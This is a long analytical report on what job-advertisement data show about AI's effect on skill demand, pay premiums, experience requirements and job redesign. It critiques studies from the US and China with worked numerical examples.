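Builders still seem to make up a large part of the total, judging by Lightcast's figures. Lightcast reports that nearly 90,000 US advertisements in 2025, or 0.23% of all of them, asked for skills in agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. That implies about 39 million advertisements in total, so the 2.5% that asked for AI skills come to just under a million. Python, a programming language, was the most common specialised skill in these AI advertisements and appeared in 258,674, or about a quarter. Some of the rest must also be for engineers, since Lightcast found fast long-term growth in skills such as Amazon Web Services, which firms use to run software at scale.

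Demand for AI literacy is harder to see in job advertisements. An employer may ask for "familiarity with AI tools", or may expect it without saying so, as most employers no longer mention email. Mentions of specific products are one clue. Dynamic Business reports that in SEEK's data for September 2026, mentions of Claude rose 274% in a quarter and mentions of Google's Gemini rose 156%. These figures don't include the number of advertisements, and a rise from 10 to 37 would be a 270% increase. An advertisement that mentions Claude might also be for either an engineer who builds software on top of it or an office worker who drafts letters with it.

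### What employers offer to pay for them

Raw comparisons of average pay in advertisements with and without AI skills have produced premiums of 20% to 28%. The best estimate with proper controls is much smaller. It comes from *New Skills, Higher Pay?* (Koll, Li and Tavares, 2026), by three economists at the International Monetary Fund, which uses 53 million US advertisements from Lightcast that stated pay between 2020 and 2024. The paper counts a skill as new if less than 1% of all the advertisements that ever listed it date from 2010 or 2011. The economists used ChatGPT to sort the new skills into skills for developing AI, skills for using it, and others. Advertisements with a skill in using AI tools offered about 4% more pay than comparable ones, and those with an AI development skill offered about 9% more.

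Here is how a 4% premium can look like one of 26%. In this invented example, employers in both occupations pay exactly 4% more for an AI skill:

| Hourly pay (invented) | No AI skill | AI skill | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistants | $25.00 | $26.00 | 4% |
| Data analysts | $40.00 | $41.60 | 4% |
| Share of advertisements for analysts | 20% | 60% | |
| Average of all advertisements | $28.00 | $35.36 | 26% |

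Most of the 26% pay difference arises because employers who ask for AI skills are more often hiring analysts, who would have been paid well anyway. To remove this effect, Koll and colleagues compared advertisements within the same occupation and year and adjusted for county and the number of skills listed.

Differences between firms also inflate the raw figure. A bank with a large technology budget may be more likely than a local shop to ask for AI skills, and may also pay its receptionists more. Koll and colleagues estimated a pay premium of 6.5% for new skills of every kind, controlling for occupation, industry and county. The premium fell to 4.3% when they also compared advertisements from the same firm, so about a third of the first estimate came from better-paying firms asking for new skills more often.

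In their tightest comparison, which also controls for the exact combination of industry, occupation and county, the premium for using AI drops to 1.4% and the premium for developing it to just under 6%. The premium for new skills unrelated to AI is 1.6%. Employers were therefore paying no more for skills in using AI tools than for other new skills. This fits Koll and colleagues' explanation that AI literacy is easy to acquire and AI development skills are scarce.

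There is an argument for using the larger estimates. If learning to use AI helps an office assistant become an analyst, or move to a firm that pays everyone better, the controls remove that gain in pay. The tightly controlled estimate measures only whether an employer offers more for the same job when it adds an AI skill to the requirements. Someone deciding whether to take a course would want to know the total gain, but the raw premium doesn't measure that either, because most people in the better jobs also have other qualifications.

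Even the tight estimates need some caution. The controls do not include the experience an employer asks for, so a senior vacancy and a junior one in the same occupation can look alike. Offered pay is often a range, and Koll and colleagues use the midpoint. When they kept only advertisements with a single stated wage, the premium for new skills in general fell from 2.4% to 1.4%. The "AI user" skills also differ from what employers would call AI literacy in 2026, because they include many data-analysis and cloud-computing skills and the data stop in 2024, before most employers had much experience of language models.

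New skills don't always raise pay. In media and communications, advertisements asking for new skills offered 3% to 4% less. Koll and colleagues suggest that in some fields new requirements accompany the standardisation or automation of the work. That would fit Autor and Thompson's account of inventory clerks, in which software made the job easier to fill. These figures describe advertised pay, and only experiments can establish whether recruiters choose applicants who have AI skills.

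### What advertisements leave out

Lightcast collects advertisements from many sites, so coverage is not the main weakness of its data. Lightcast estimates that it has captured on average 92.6% of the job openings in the official US survey since 2013. Its data match official employment statistics closely by state (a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect) and less closely by occupation (0.74). Vacancies that employers do not advertise online are often in small firms and union hiring halls. Lightcast removes repeated advertisements only if they appear within 60 days of each other.

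Staffing agencies also complicate the analysis because they place a large share of online advertisements, often from templates, and their name appears instead of the employer's. When Koll and colleagues excluded these advertisements, the premium for new skills shrank but did not disappear.

Researchers use software to turn the free text of job advertisements into a list of skills, and the result depends on the wording. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (Chen, Sun and Yuan, 2026) gives the example of an employer who asks for proficiency in Python and R for data analysis. Standard methods find three skills in that request. If the employer asks for proficiency in "relevant software" for data analysis instead, they find one, though the job probably requires just as much skill. Language models have changed how employers write, so they will also change the skills that researchers count.

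### When AI writes the advertisement

Wiles and Horton (2024), in *More, but Worse*, ran an experiment on a large online marketplace for freelance work in June and July 2023. They randomly divided about 182,000 employers who were starting to write their first advertisement into two groups. Employers in the treatment group could type a sentence or two about the job and receive a complete draft from a language model, and 75% of those who posted a job chose to. The control group wrote their own. One employer wanted somebody to build an Excel database showing how often a search term appeared in certain business publications. The draft listed strong knowledge of Excel and added four requirements the employer had not mentioned: experience with large data sets, research skills, attention to detail and time management.

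Employers could edit the drafts but made few changes. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical text, advertisements by employers who accepted a draft scored 0.89 when compared with it, while those written without one scored about 0.3. Average writing time fell from 8 minutes to 4.5. The median advertisement grew from 56 words to 88, and advertisements became more similar to one another.

The average number of skills listed did not change, but it rose in some fields and fell in others. Software advertisements gained 0.30 skills on a base of 4.5, and design advertisements gained 0.26. Writing advertisements lost 0.22 and administrative ones lost 0.44, or 9% of their total. A researcher without access to the experiment who compared administrative with software jobs before and after the tool arrived would find, using difference-in-differences, that administrative jobs lost about 0.7 skills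 relative to software jobs. It would look as if AI had redesigned the jobs, simplifying clerical work and making technical work more demanding, although the only changes were in how employers wrote their advertisements and which employers went on to publish them.

The experiment is old for this technology, and it involved first-time employers on a freelance site, who have no personnel department to check the text. A large company that reuses approved wording might be affected less. But models are now much better, and employers can use one without waiting for a job site to offer it. A newer model or another prompt could also change the direction of the effect on each occupation.

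Employers who were offered an AI-written draft were also about 20% more likely to publish an advertisement, but the share of all employers in the experiment who hired someone stayed at about 5%. Wiles and Horton think the tool encouraged people with little need for a worker to advertise, and led others to put less thought into describing what they wanted. If this has happened elsewhere, vacancy counts since 2023 overstate employers' willingness to hire.

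Chen and colleagues found that AI can also make advertisements more informative. They studied 14 million advertisements from Chinese listed firms between 2018 and 2022, and measured each firm's AI capability by its stock of AI patents. When a firm's stock grew, it listed more skills, both those that official descriptions associate with the occupation and others. It also used fewer vague phrases such as "familiar with" and described the same job more consistently. Some of the additional skills were missing from the 2018 occupational standards but appeared in the 2022 revision. To check that AI was the cause, Chen and colleagues used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, which gives some firms more AI patents by chance.

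The data end in 2022, so these firms were not using ChatGPT to draft their advertisements. Chen and colleagues argue that AI helped the firms understand their own jobs better. But firms with more AI patents may instead have given their staff broader work, in which case the longer lists describe a real change. The examiners' leniency does not show which explanation is right, because a patent granted by a lenient examiner could lead a firm to reorganise its work as well as its recruitment. Some of the skills later entered the official standards, which suggests that at least part of the change was real.

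A longer list of skills can therefore mean that the job is more demanding, that the firm is describing the same job better, or that an AI model added skills such as "attention to detail" when drafting the advertisement. Comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to AI will not remove this problem if marketing agencies, for example, start using AI to write advertisements sooner than care homes, which seems likely. Koll and colleagues control for the number of skills listed, which helps when AI pads the list but not when it replaces one skill with another.

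The growth in AI mentions is probably too large to be a side effect of drafting tools. The shifts in Wiles and Horton's experiment were 4% to 9% of the skills listed, while Lightcast's count of AI advertisements rose 55% in one year. To account for that rise, drafting tools would often have to add AI requirements that employers had not asked for. Mentions of named tools such as Python or Claude are safer evidence than mentions of general traits, because an employer who doesn't use a product has a reason to delete it from a draft. Employers have little reason to delete "time management" or "strong communication skills", so small trends in such phrases are the least reliable.

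## Job advertisements: what happened to writing, communication and experience requirements

Small changes in how often advertisements use phrases such as "strong communication skills" may only reflect how employers draft them, but some reported changes are large. In the year after ChatGPT's release, advertisements asking for report writing and similar skills fell by about a fifth at US companies in industries exposed to AI, relative to less exposed companies. Yet Lightcast reports that employers want communication, leadership and problem solving more than ever. Employers of software developers also began to ask for more experience in the year after ChatGPT's release.

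### Report writing at listed companies

The evidence for the fall in writing requirements comes from *Skill Deprioritization*, in which Devigili, Yilmaz and colleagues followed the Lightcast advertisements of 1,820 listed US companies for 12 months before and 12 months after the release. They sorted 657 skills into ten categories of work that every organisation has to do. Written communication covers report writing, professional writing and project documentation, while spoken communication covers speaking, presenting and active listening. They tried to exclude communication with customers and other outsiders, so their results concern the reports that staff write for one another, not the copy that a marketing assistant writes for clients.

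The predictions start from the mathematics of queues. Problems reach an organisation at random, and each one waits until somebody is free to deal with it. Suppose that, on average, each employee at an agency brings their manager one question an hour and the manager takes 10 minutes to answer it. If λ questions arrive per hour and the manager can answer μ per hour, the average wait in the simplest kind of queue is λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours. With four staff, λ is 4 and μ is 6, so a question waits 4/12 of an hour, or 20 minutes. If a language model cuts the answering time to 5 minutes, μ rises to 12, and the manager can supervise nine staff with an average wait of 9/36 of an hour, or 15 minutes. An agency with 36 staff could then have four managers instead of nine.

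This predicts that firms need fewer people for any work that AI speeds up, but Devigili and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show which skills employers will drop first, so they consider each kind of work separately. They argue that demand for communication skills should fall early, because staff who can ask a model to find and summarise information need fewer colleagues to write reports for them. Demand for skill in settling disputes between colleagues should change later, if at all.

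They tested this with difference-in-differences, comparing 966 exposed firms with 854 others. They counted a firm as exposed if its industry mostly advertised for occupations that language models could affect. The table shows some of the results, with percentages and ranges calculated from their published estimates. The 95% range covers the values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Skills asked for | Change in advertisements at exposed firms, relative to others | 95% range | Change after adjusting for total advertisements |
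|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and scheduling | −23.0% | −32% to −12% | −22.2% |
| Written communication | −21.4% | −33% to −8% | −22.9% |
| Spoken communication | −18.5% | −31% to −3% | −18.3% |
| Conflict resolution | −20.1% | −38% to +3% | −18.6% |

Devigili and colleagues estimate that demand for conflict resolution fell by 20%, almost the same as for writing. They report no significant change, because the range around the estimate includes zero, and suggest that the skill depends more on human judgement. The range is wide partly because few advertisements mention conflict resolution (about 14 a month at the average firm, against 60 for written communication). When they classified firms by how many of their industry's advertisements were for non-routine thinking jobs, demand for conflict resolution fell significantly too. The study therefore doesn't show that demand for writing fell while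 demand for conflict resolution held steady.

All these figures count advertisements, so a bank that halves its hiring also halves its advertisements for people who can write reports, even if its requirements for each job stay the same. Devigili and colleagues adjusted for each firm's total advertisements, and the falls hardly changed, as the last column shows. But that adjustment may be too weak. Their model estimates percentage changes, but it seems to include the total as a plain number, because the total's coefficient rounds to 0.000. In such a model, losing 50 advertisements has the same percentage effect on a firm that had 100 as on a firm that had 10,000. A small firm that halved its hiring would therefore get almost no adjustment, and most of the fall in its advertisements for writing skills would look like a loss of interest in writing.

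Several other results also look like a general cut in hiring. Seven of the ten categories fell by 18% to 24%, including conflict resolution, which should have changed later according to the theory. The most exposed industries include banks, insurers and consumer lenders, while the least exposed include trucking, couriers and waste collection. Interest rates were rising steeply in these months, which probably hurt lenders more than waste collectors. Devigili and colleagues repeated the analysis without firms in information and professional services, which removed most technology companies but kept the lenders.

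Advertisements asking for writing skills were already down by about 20% between December 2022 and February 2023, when few companies had started using ChatGPT. Devigili and colleagues attribute this early fall to managers' expectations. The fall reached 22% after OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. They interpret the increase as a response to better technology, but the two-point difference is well within the margin of error.

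Some of their checks support their findings. When they moved ChatGPT's release 6, 9 or 12 months earlier in the analysis, they found almost no effect, so something did change around the end of 2022. The result for writing also held up better than the one for speaking, which lost significance when they matched firms of similar size and finances. They also classified firms by exposure to all kinds of AI, including image recognition and game-playing, and found no effect on written or spoken communication. They take this as a sign that language models in particular caused the fall, but it also shows how much the result depends on which industries count as exposed. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), an analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares occupations instead of industries and finds little sign of a distinct AI-driven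 fall in advertisements.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two changes that could explain the fall in writing requirements: employers could be redesigning existing jobs, or hiring could be shifting towards jobs that involve less writing. A count of skills cannot separate the two. *Skill Deprioritization* offers some evidence of a shift in hiring. Exposed firms' advertisements for managers, who write many of the reports, fell by about a quarter after adjusting for advertisements for other staff.

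### Experience requirements for software developers

Studying a single occupation avoids comparing employers as different as banks and waste collectors. In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) used Lightcast's US advertisements for software developers. They classed jobs asking for up to three years' experience as junior and those asking for four or more as senior. In the year after ChatGPT's release, junior advertisements fell by about 14% relative to senior ones. This relative fall was 11% to 13% steeper than in other computing occupations. Mechanical engineering, where junior staff do more hands-on work, had no similar relative fall.

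The average experience that employers asked for rose by about four months, from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later. Westby and colleagues asked whether employers had advertised more senior job titles or had asked for more experience under the same titles. Either change can raise the average by a similar amount. Suppose 80% of advertisements are for software engineers with 4 years' experience and 20% are for principal engineers with 10, so the average is 5.2. If employers ask software engineers for 4.4 years instead, the average rises to 5.52. If the requirements stay the same but the share of principal engineers grows to 25%, it rises to 5.5.

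To separate the two, Westby and colleagues first kept the old mix of titles and let the requirements change, which raised the average by 0.35 years. Then they held the requirements constant and let the mix change, which raised it by 0.01 years. They conclude that employers redefined entry-level work by raising requirements for similar jobs.

But advertisements with the same title may describe different jobs. A "software engineer" can be a new graduate or someone with ten years of experience. If a company stops advertising for graduates but keeps advertising for experienced engineers under that title, the average experience required rises even though the requirements for each job haven't changed. The 0.35-year increase therefore can't be due to a shift between titles, but it could be due to a shift towards more senior jobs within the same title.

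It also matters how many advertisements give no figure for experience at all:

| Share of software advertisements | October 2021 | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more years | 47.8% | 49.6% | 50.9% |
| Three years or less | 20.9% | 20.2% | 14.5% |
| No experience listed | 31.2% | 30.2% | 34.6% |

In the year after October 2022, the share of job advertisements asking for three years of experience or less fell by nearly 6 percentage points. The share asking for four or more years rose by only about 1 point, and the share listing no experience requirement rose by more than 4. Some employers may therefore have deleted a line such as "one to two years' experience" without asking for more. That alone would raise the average requirement, because the average can include only advertisements that state a number.

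Westby and colleagues tried to rule this out. They trained a statistical model to predict from the other details whether an advertisement without a stated requirement was junior or senior, and it was right about 74% of the time. The model also classified a larger share of these advertisements as senior just after ChatGPT's release. However, they trained it on advertisements from 2021 to 2023 and included the month and year among its inputs. It could have learned that advertisements became more senior after November 2022 and applied that pattern to the ones without a stated requirement.

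The most serious rival explanation is the slump in software hiring. In the main sample, the number of advertisements fell by 58% in the year to October 2023. Earlier research by Modestino found that employers tend to raise their requirements when many people are looking for work and lower them when few are. The comparison with other computing occupations removes this effect only if hiring in those occupations fell as sharply. The ratio of junior to senior advertisements fell most in hotels and restaurants, which had rapidly expanded their use of software during the pandemic. That looks more like the end of a boom than an effect of language models, although the ratio also fell sharply in information and professional services, where AI is a more likely cause.

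Only experience requirements rose. The share of software advertisements asking for at least a bachelor's degree was 55.1% in October 2022 and 54.3% a year later. In the United Kingdom, degree requirements for AI jobs fell by 15% between 2018 and 2024, according to research by Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany cited in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026). The same paper describes a more extreme shift towards experienced hires in South Korea, where large companies used to recruit new software engineers in cohorts. Leading technology firms have stopped open recruitment of juniors and hire experienced people as needed. Advertisements in the information technology sector fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% of them were for entry-level jobs.

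This pattern fits Autor and Thompson's account of expertise if AI took over routine coding and left the harder work of design and review. In that case, their theory predicts higher requirements, fewer jobs and higher pay. Westby and colleagues found higher requirements and fewer junior vacancies, but they did not study pay.

### What software employers asked of juniors

Westby and colleagues also conclude that the remaining junior jobs shifted towards interpersonal communication, problem solving and attention to detail. The evidence for communication is very weak. For each skill, they calculated the share of advertisements naming it that were for junior jobs. They fitted a straight line to that share from October 2021 to October 2022, extended it to November 2023, and compared the predicted share with the actual one. For interpersonal communication, the predicted share was zero and the actual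 share was 20.85%, so they report a gain of 20.85 percentage points.

A straight line through a falling share eventually reaches zero, whatever employers do. If a share drops from 24% to 12% in one year, the line reaches zero the next. It is implausible that no advertisement asking for interpersonal communication would be for a junior job, so the "gain" mostly reflects how badly the line fits. For problem solving, the actual junior share was 16.66% against a predicted 13.09%, and for attention to detail it was 25.17% against 23.19%. These gaps are more believable but small, and they depend on the same kind of projection.

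According to the formula in the paper's appendix, 20.85% of the advertisements that ask for interpersonal communication are junior. The paper's caption instead describes the figure as the share of junior advertisements that ask for the skill. If 1,000 advertisements name the skill, 200 of them junior, and 200 senior advertisements then stop mentioning it, the junior share rises from 20% to 25% even though the junior advertisements have not changed.

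The paper overstates the fall in software advertisements that asked for AI skills because it divides by the later number instead of the earlier one. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior advertisements of this kind fell from 1,915 to 1,029, a drop of 46%, not the 86.1% the paper reports. Senior ones fell from 4,338 to 3,934, which is 9%, not 10.3%. The junior drop is much larger even after correction, so the conclusion that AI skills did not protect entry-level jobs still holds. But the 110 skills counted are mostly AI development skills, such as neural networks and PyTorch, a toolkit for building models. The figures therefore don't show whether employers wanted juniors with AI literacy, such as the ability to check code that a model had written.

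### Skills that employers request alongside AI tools

Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Adoption and Higher Order Skills*, looked for jobs that involve using AI by searching for advertisements that name it. Of 8.4 million advertisements from 596 listed US firms between 2021 and 2024, 34,584 mentioned ChatGPT, Copilot, large language models or similar terms. The researchers sorted the skills in each advertisement into ten groups and calculated each group's percentage of the total. "Cognitive" skills, which include problem solving, research and critical thinking, made up 2.8% of the skills in an average advertisement. The percentage was 1.2 percentage points higher in advertisements that named an AI tool, a gap equal to 43.7% of the average. The percentage for self-management skills, such as being organised and meeting deadlines, was 44% lower.

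These figures compare different jobs at the same point in time. More than half of the AI advertisements were for computing and mathematical jobs, which need a lot of problem solving anyway. The cognitive gap persisted when Gulati and colleagues compared advertisements for the same type of role, but the employers who named an AI tool may still have been offering harder work.

The comparison over time is better evidence of what AI changed. It covers the 3,629 types of role in which at least one advertisement named an AI tool, and compares them before and after November 2022 with other roles in the same occupation. Demand for cognitive skills did not change significantly. AI tools seem to have gone first to jobs that already asked for more problem solving, and there is no sign that they raised the demand for it. Demand for social skills, which include communication, teamwork, negotiation and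 presentation, fell by 0.14 points, or 4.5% of its average level. Demand for writing, which was measured separately, did not change significantly.

The study found no change in writing requirements, and it would probably have detected a fall of a fifth. Writing made up 0.635% of the skills in an average advertisement, so a fall of that size would be about 0.13 percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in social skills that the study did detect. The study could still have missed such a fall if employers were dropping writing throughout an occupation, because the comparison group would then have changed as well.

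Even the small fall in social skills need not mean that employers valued them less. Suppose an advertisement lists ten skills, including communication. If the employer adds ChatGPT and Copilot, communication drops from 10% of the list to 8.3%, even if the employer wants it just as much. Gulati and colleagues adjust for the length of the list, but a list that includes two AI tools still has two fewer other skills than a list of the same length without them.

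Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues (2024), in *Complement or substitute?*, found a more optimistic result in about 30 million advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Advertisements that asked for AI development skills were more likely than others to ask for teamwork, analytical thinking and resilience. In companies, industries and regions with more AI advertisements, advertisements for other jobs were also more likely to ask for such skills. They counted an advertisement if it listed at least one of these skills, so listing more AI tools in an advertisement could not lower their figure.

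This looks like the opposite of Gulati and colleagues' result for social skills, but Mäkelä and colleagues mainly compared places with more and less AI, while Gulati and colleagues followed the same types of role over time. A consultancy with many data scientists may always have wanted more teamwork from its staff than a warehouse has, and Mäkelä and colleagues acknowledge that their company-level result may only reflect such differences.

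They also looked at skills that AI might replace, including summarisation and translation, which are close to writing. In the United States, demand for these skills was lower where AI was more common, but not in the other countries. Customer service accounts for most of the American result, so that result is weak evidence that employers stopped asking people to write.

### How communication can rise while writing falls

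Some of the disagreement is arithmetic. In this invented example, employers advertise less, and each advertisement lists more skills:

| Invented advertisements | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of advertisements | 1,000 | 800 |
| Average number of skills listed | 10 | 12 |
| Advertisements asking for communication | 400 | 360 |
| as a share of advertisements | 40% | 45% |
| as a share of all skills listed | 4.0% | 3.75% |
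| Advertisements asking for writing | 200 | 150 |
| as a share of advertisements | 20% | 18.75% |
| as a share of all skills listed | 2.0% | 1.56% |

Whether demand for communication skills rose or fell depends on how it is measured. It would fall by 10% if measured by the number of advertisements, as Devigili and colleagues did, but rise by 5 percentage points if measured by the share of advertisements that mention it, which is roughly Mäkelä and colleagues' approach. As a share of all skills, the measure Gulati and colleagues used, it would fall slightly. Demand for writing falls on all of these measures.

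*How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026), from LISER, a research institute in Luxembourg, reports that the average number of skill groups per job advertisement in Europe rose by 7.3% between 2018 and 2023. Demand for social skills rose by 8%, only slightly more than the longer lists alone would produce.

A similar problem affects Lightcast's *New Research with America Succeeds Tracks The Growing Demand for Durable Skills* (2025), which reports that 47% of US advertisements ask for three or more "durable skills", up 13 points since 2021. These are general skills such as communication, leadership and problem solving. If an advertisement already mentions leadership and communication, an employer or a drafting tool could bring the count to three by adding "teamwork". The increase also covers more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and the total does not separate writing from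 the other skills.

The 21% fall that Devigili and colleagues found is relative to less exposed firms, so it does not show that any employer asked for less writing than before. For example, if advertisements mentioning writing rose by 40% at less exposed firms and by 10% at exposed firms, the estimate would be 1.10/1.40 − 1, or −21%. Lightcast's figure is a rise across the whole market, with no comparison group, so it is compatible with a relative fall at exposed firms.

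The studies also categorize skills differently: Devigili and colleagues separate written communication, spoken communication and teamwork, while Gulati and colleagues group communication with teamwork and count writing separately. An advertisement asking for "excellent written communication" may therefore count as writing in the first study and as a social skill in the second.

A real change in the work could also raise demand for communication and lower demand for writing, but neither of the two studies that measure writing separately supports this. Once a model did most of the marketing assistant's drafting, dealing with clients grew from 20% of the job to 25%, so an agency might well care more about how an assistant talks and less about how they write. However, Devigili and colleagues found that demand for spoken communication fell almost as much as demand for written communication. Gulati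 and colleagues found a fall in demand for social skills and no significant change in demand for writing, which is closer to the reverse.

Both studies' data also end too early to show what employers ask for now that AI tools write far better and many more firms use them. Devigili and colleagues' data end in November 2023 and Gulati and colleagues' in December 2024, before the models and agents of 2026 and the recent rise in advertisements that mention AI.

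Employers also do not list everything they want. Wharton Magazine, describing an analysis by the consultancy Accenture, reports that communication is among the skills that workers mention most in their profiles and employers mention least in their advertisements. Employers may not value it much, or they may assume that every serious applicant has it and plan to check at the interview. If they assume it, a fall in mentions of writing would be weak evidence about whether a badly written application still makes a callback less likely.

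The most direct evidence on people who write for a living comes from a small study. *AI Competencies in Technical Communication*, an article on writing manuals and similar documents, examined 200 job advertisements from three US cities. Employers increasingly asked for familiarity with AI, especially in larger cities and in jobs focused on producing content, but they described these skills inconsistently. They still treated the traditional skills of the trade as essential.

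## Job advertisements: fewer openings or rewritten jobs

A fall in requests for writing skills can mean that employers have rewritten their jobs or that they now advertise different ones. The difference matters to applicants because someone with the right new skills can still get a marketing assistant's job that agencies have rewritten, but not one they have stopped advertising. A method that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 separates the two effects. She designed it to compare rates, such as death rates, between populations of different make-up, but it works for any average.

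### Splitting a change in an average

In an invented town, half the advertisements are for marketing assistants, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for care assistants, with an exposure of 0.2. The average is 0.40. Two years later, marketing assistants account for only 40% of advertisements, and agencies have taken some drafting out of the job, so its exposure is 0.5. The average is now 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, a fall of 0.08. The Kitagawa decomposition splits that fall into three parts:

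| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reallocation (new shares, old exposure) | (0.4 − 0.5) × 0.6 + (0.6 − 0.5) × 0.2 | −0.04 |
| Redesign (old shares, new exposure) | 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.6) + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.2) | −0.05 |
| Interaction (both changes at once) | (0.4 − 0.5) × (0.5 − 0.6) | +0.01 |
| Total | 0.32 − 0.40 | −0.08 |

The redesign line applies the lower exposure to half of all advertisements, which was marketing assistants' old share. Their share is now only 40%, so the line overstates the fall by 0.01, and the interaction term corrects this.

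The calculation uses shares, so it cannot show whether any openings disappeared. If the town began with 100 advertisements of each kind, marketing advertisements could have fallen to 67, or care homes could have expanded and placed 150, with the other kind unchanged. Either change gives marketing a 40% share and care a 60% share, and a reallocation of −0.04. If every employer in town halved its advertising, all three terms would be zero.

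### Nine million American advertisements

Wang and colleagues applied this method to Lightcast's US data. They divided the market into 25,349 cells, each a combination of occupation, industry and seniority, and drew a random 5% of the advertisements in each cell every half-year. That gave them 9.4 million of the 188 million advertisements that appeared between January 2021 and June 2025.

One language model extracted three to ten tasks from each advertisement. A second model sorted the tasks into the three exposure classes used by Eloundou and colleagues, and tasks tied to specialised skills counted double in the exposure score. An advertisement for a technical consultant scored 0.87 because nearly all the work was building software. One for a shop assistant scored 0.07 because its only exposed task, monitoring stock, needed extra software.

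Average exposure rose to 0.415 in early 2022 and fell to about 0.38 in the second half of 2023. It partly recovered in 2024, but by the second quarter of 2025 it was 0.020 (about 5%) below its 2021 average. Until mid-2023 employers were generally shifting towards more exposed jobs, and the content of comparable jobs hardly changed. From the third quarter of 2023, both shifts between jobs (reallocation) and changes in job content (redesign) lowered the average. The table shows how much each contributed from then on.

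| Advertisements | Reallocation | Redesign | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.0% | 39.5% | 8.5% |
| Junior | 60.2% | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| Intermediate | 47.7% | 45.0% | 7.3% |
| Senior | 70.8% | 24.0% | 5.2% |

Wang and colleagues calculated these percentages by adding up the size of each component over all the quarters, ignoring whether it was positive or negative, and dividing by the sum of all three. The results are therefore not quite shares of the decline, as they describe them. The same method would give the invented town 40% reallocation, 50% redesign and 10% interaction, even though the interaction pushed the average up.

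For senior jobs, most of the change came from employers advertising a different mix of jobs. Wang and colleagues stress that junior jobs changed in all three ways. The interaction is large because employers placed more junior advertisements where exposure was falling and fewer where it was rising. But redesign accounted for a smaller share of the change among junior jobs than in any other group, which does not fit the idea that employers are rewriting entry-level work the most.

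The seniority labels are also crude. Lightcast labels a job junior or senior only if the advertisement clearly says so, and counts the other 87% of the sample as intermediate. That group would often include a marketing assistant's first job. The junior and senior results each rest on about 600,000 advertisements spread over many cells, and a cell with 20 advertisements in a half-year contributes just one to the sample. Such random error increases the size of every component, whichever direction it goes, so it may account for some of the large interaction among junior jobs.

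The timing fits poorly with an explanation based on AI. By the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, average exposure had already fallen by 0.014 from its peak. Employers began moving away from the more exposed senior jobs in the second quarter of 2022, just as interest rates started to rise. Average exposure then dropped by 0.016 in the third quarter of 2023 alone and regained most of that within a year. Wang and colleagues note that office versions of the tools, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, arrived at about that time, but don't claim that these caused the change. Employers are unlikely to have rewritten so many job descriptions in three months, so the drop looks more like a change in who was advertising or in how Lightcast collected the data.

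To test whether the end of the hiring boom explains the results, Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation within each of about 20 broad sectors, so that a slump in finance or technology would not count as reallocation. The estimate for redesign hardly changed. The estimate for reallocation shrank but stayed negative from late 2023. A weak economy could still cause shifts within a sector.

They also used a second method to trace the fall in exposure to changes in the features of advertised jobs. Changes in the mix of occupations accounted for about 90% of the fall they could trace this way. Remote work had a small effect. Remote jobs have an average exposure of 0.645, against 0.386 for others, and their share of advertisements fell from 6.1% to 5.1%, so some of the decline in exposure may come from employers calling staff back to the office.

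### Errors in the scoring

Some mistakes by the language models would do little harm. If a model overrates accountants' exposure by the same amount in 2021 and 2025, the redesign term is still correct, although the reallocation term would be wrong if accountants' share of advertisements had changed. Mistakes that grow over time are more serious because the change to be explained is so small. If employers described some tasks differently in 2025, the model might class them as unexposed after classing them as directly exposed in 2021. If this happened to two tasks in every hundred, the average would fall by 0.02, as much as the whole decline.

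Employers now describe jobs differently, partly because language models write the advertisements. An advertisement with four equally weighted tasks, two of them directly exposed to AI, has an exposure score of 0.5. If a drafting tool adds "build good relationships with clients", which is not directly exposed, the score drops to 0.4 although the work is the same.

Wang and colleagues' scores, averaged by occupation, agree closely with those of Eloundou and colleagues. This is good evidence that the scores rank occupations sensibly, but it doesn't test whether they can detect a small change in the same occupation over four years. The results did not depend on how much credit Wang and colleagues gave to tasks that need extra software. In one of their two worked examples, the shop assistant scores 0.07 but should score 0.09 by the published weights. This may be only an error in the table, but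 the difference is as large as the fall in the average.

Apparent redesign within a cell can also be reallocation between narrower groups of jobs, as with software engineers at different levels of experience. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found very wide differences in exposure within occupations in China. Advertisements for production workers have an average exposure below 0.2 at the lowest wages and about 0.48 at high wages, where the work is mostly quality documents and coordination. If factories stopped advertising the better-paid jobs, the occupation's average exposure would fall without any employer rewriting an advertisement.

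### A Chinese study that disagrees about redesign

Chen, Fang and colleagues collected 752.6 million advertisements from five Chinese recruitment sites between January 2022 and June 2026. They built a catalogue of about 65,000 tasks and requirements from employers' phrases and had a language model score each entry once, rather than score each advertisement. They then searched every advertisement for those entries, so the same phrase gets the same score in every year.

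Between the last quarter of 2023 and April 2026, average exposure fell by 0.012 on the three sites with the most consistent coverage. It also fell when Chen, Fang and colleagues left out property, construction and software, the sectors with the most obvious slumps of their own. When they held each occupation's weight at its 2023 level, exposure rose by 0.012. The changing mix of occupations therefore lowered the average by 0.024, and changes within occupations offset half of that. Wang and colleagues found that job redesign lowered exposure in the United States, while here it raised exposure slightly.

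The two countries may simply differ, but the methods and periods studied may also explain the different results. Scoring each phrase only once keeps the model from judging similar work differently in different years, but it also means that the search can miss tasks that employers describe in unusual words. The Chinese average includes requirements, such as an English certificate, as well as tasks, so it can change when employers ask for different qualifications for the same work. The Chinese comparison also starts after the sharp American drop of late 2023, but this can't fully explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues found that redesign became more important after that date.

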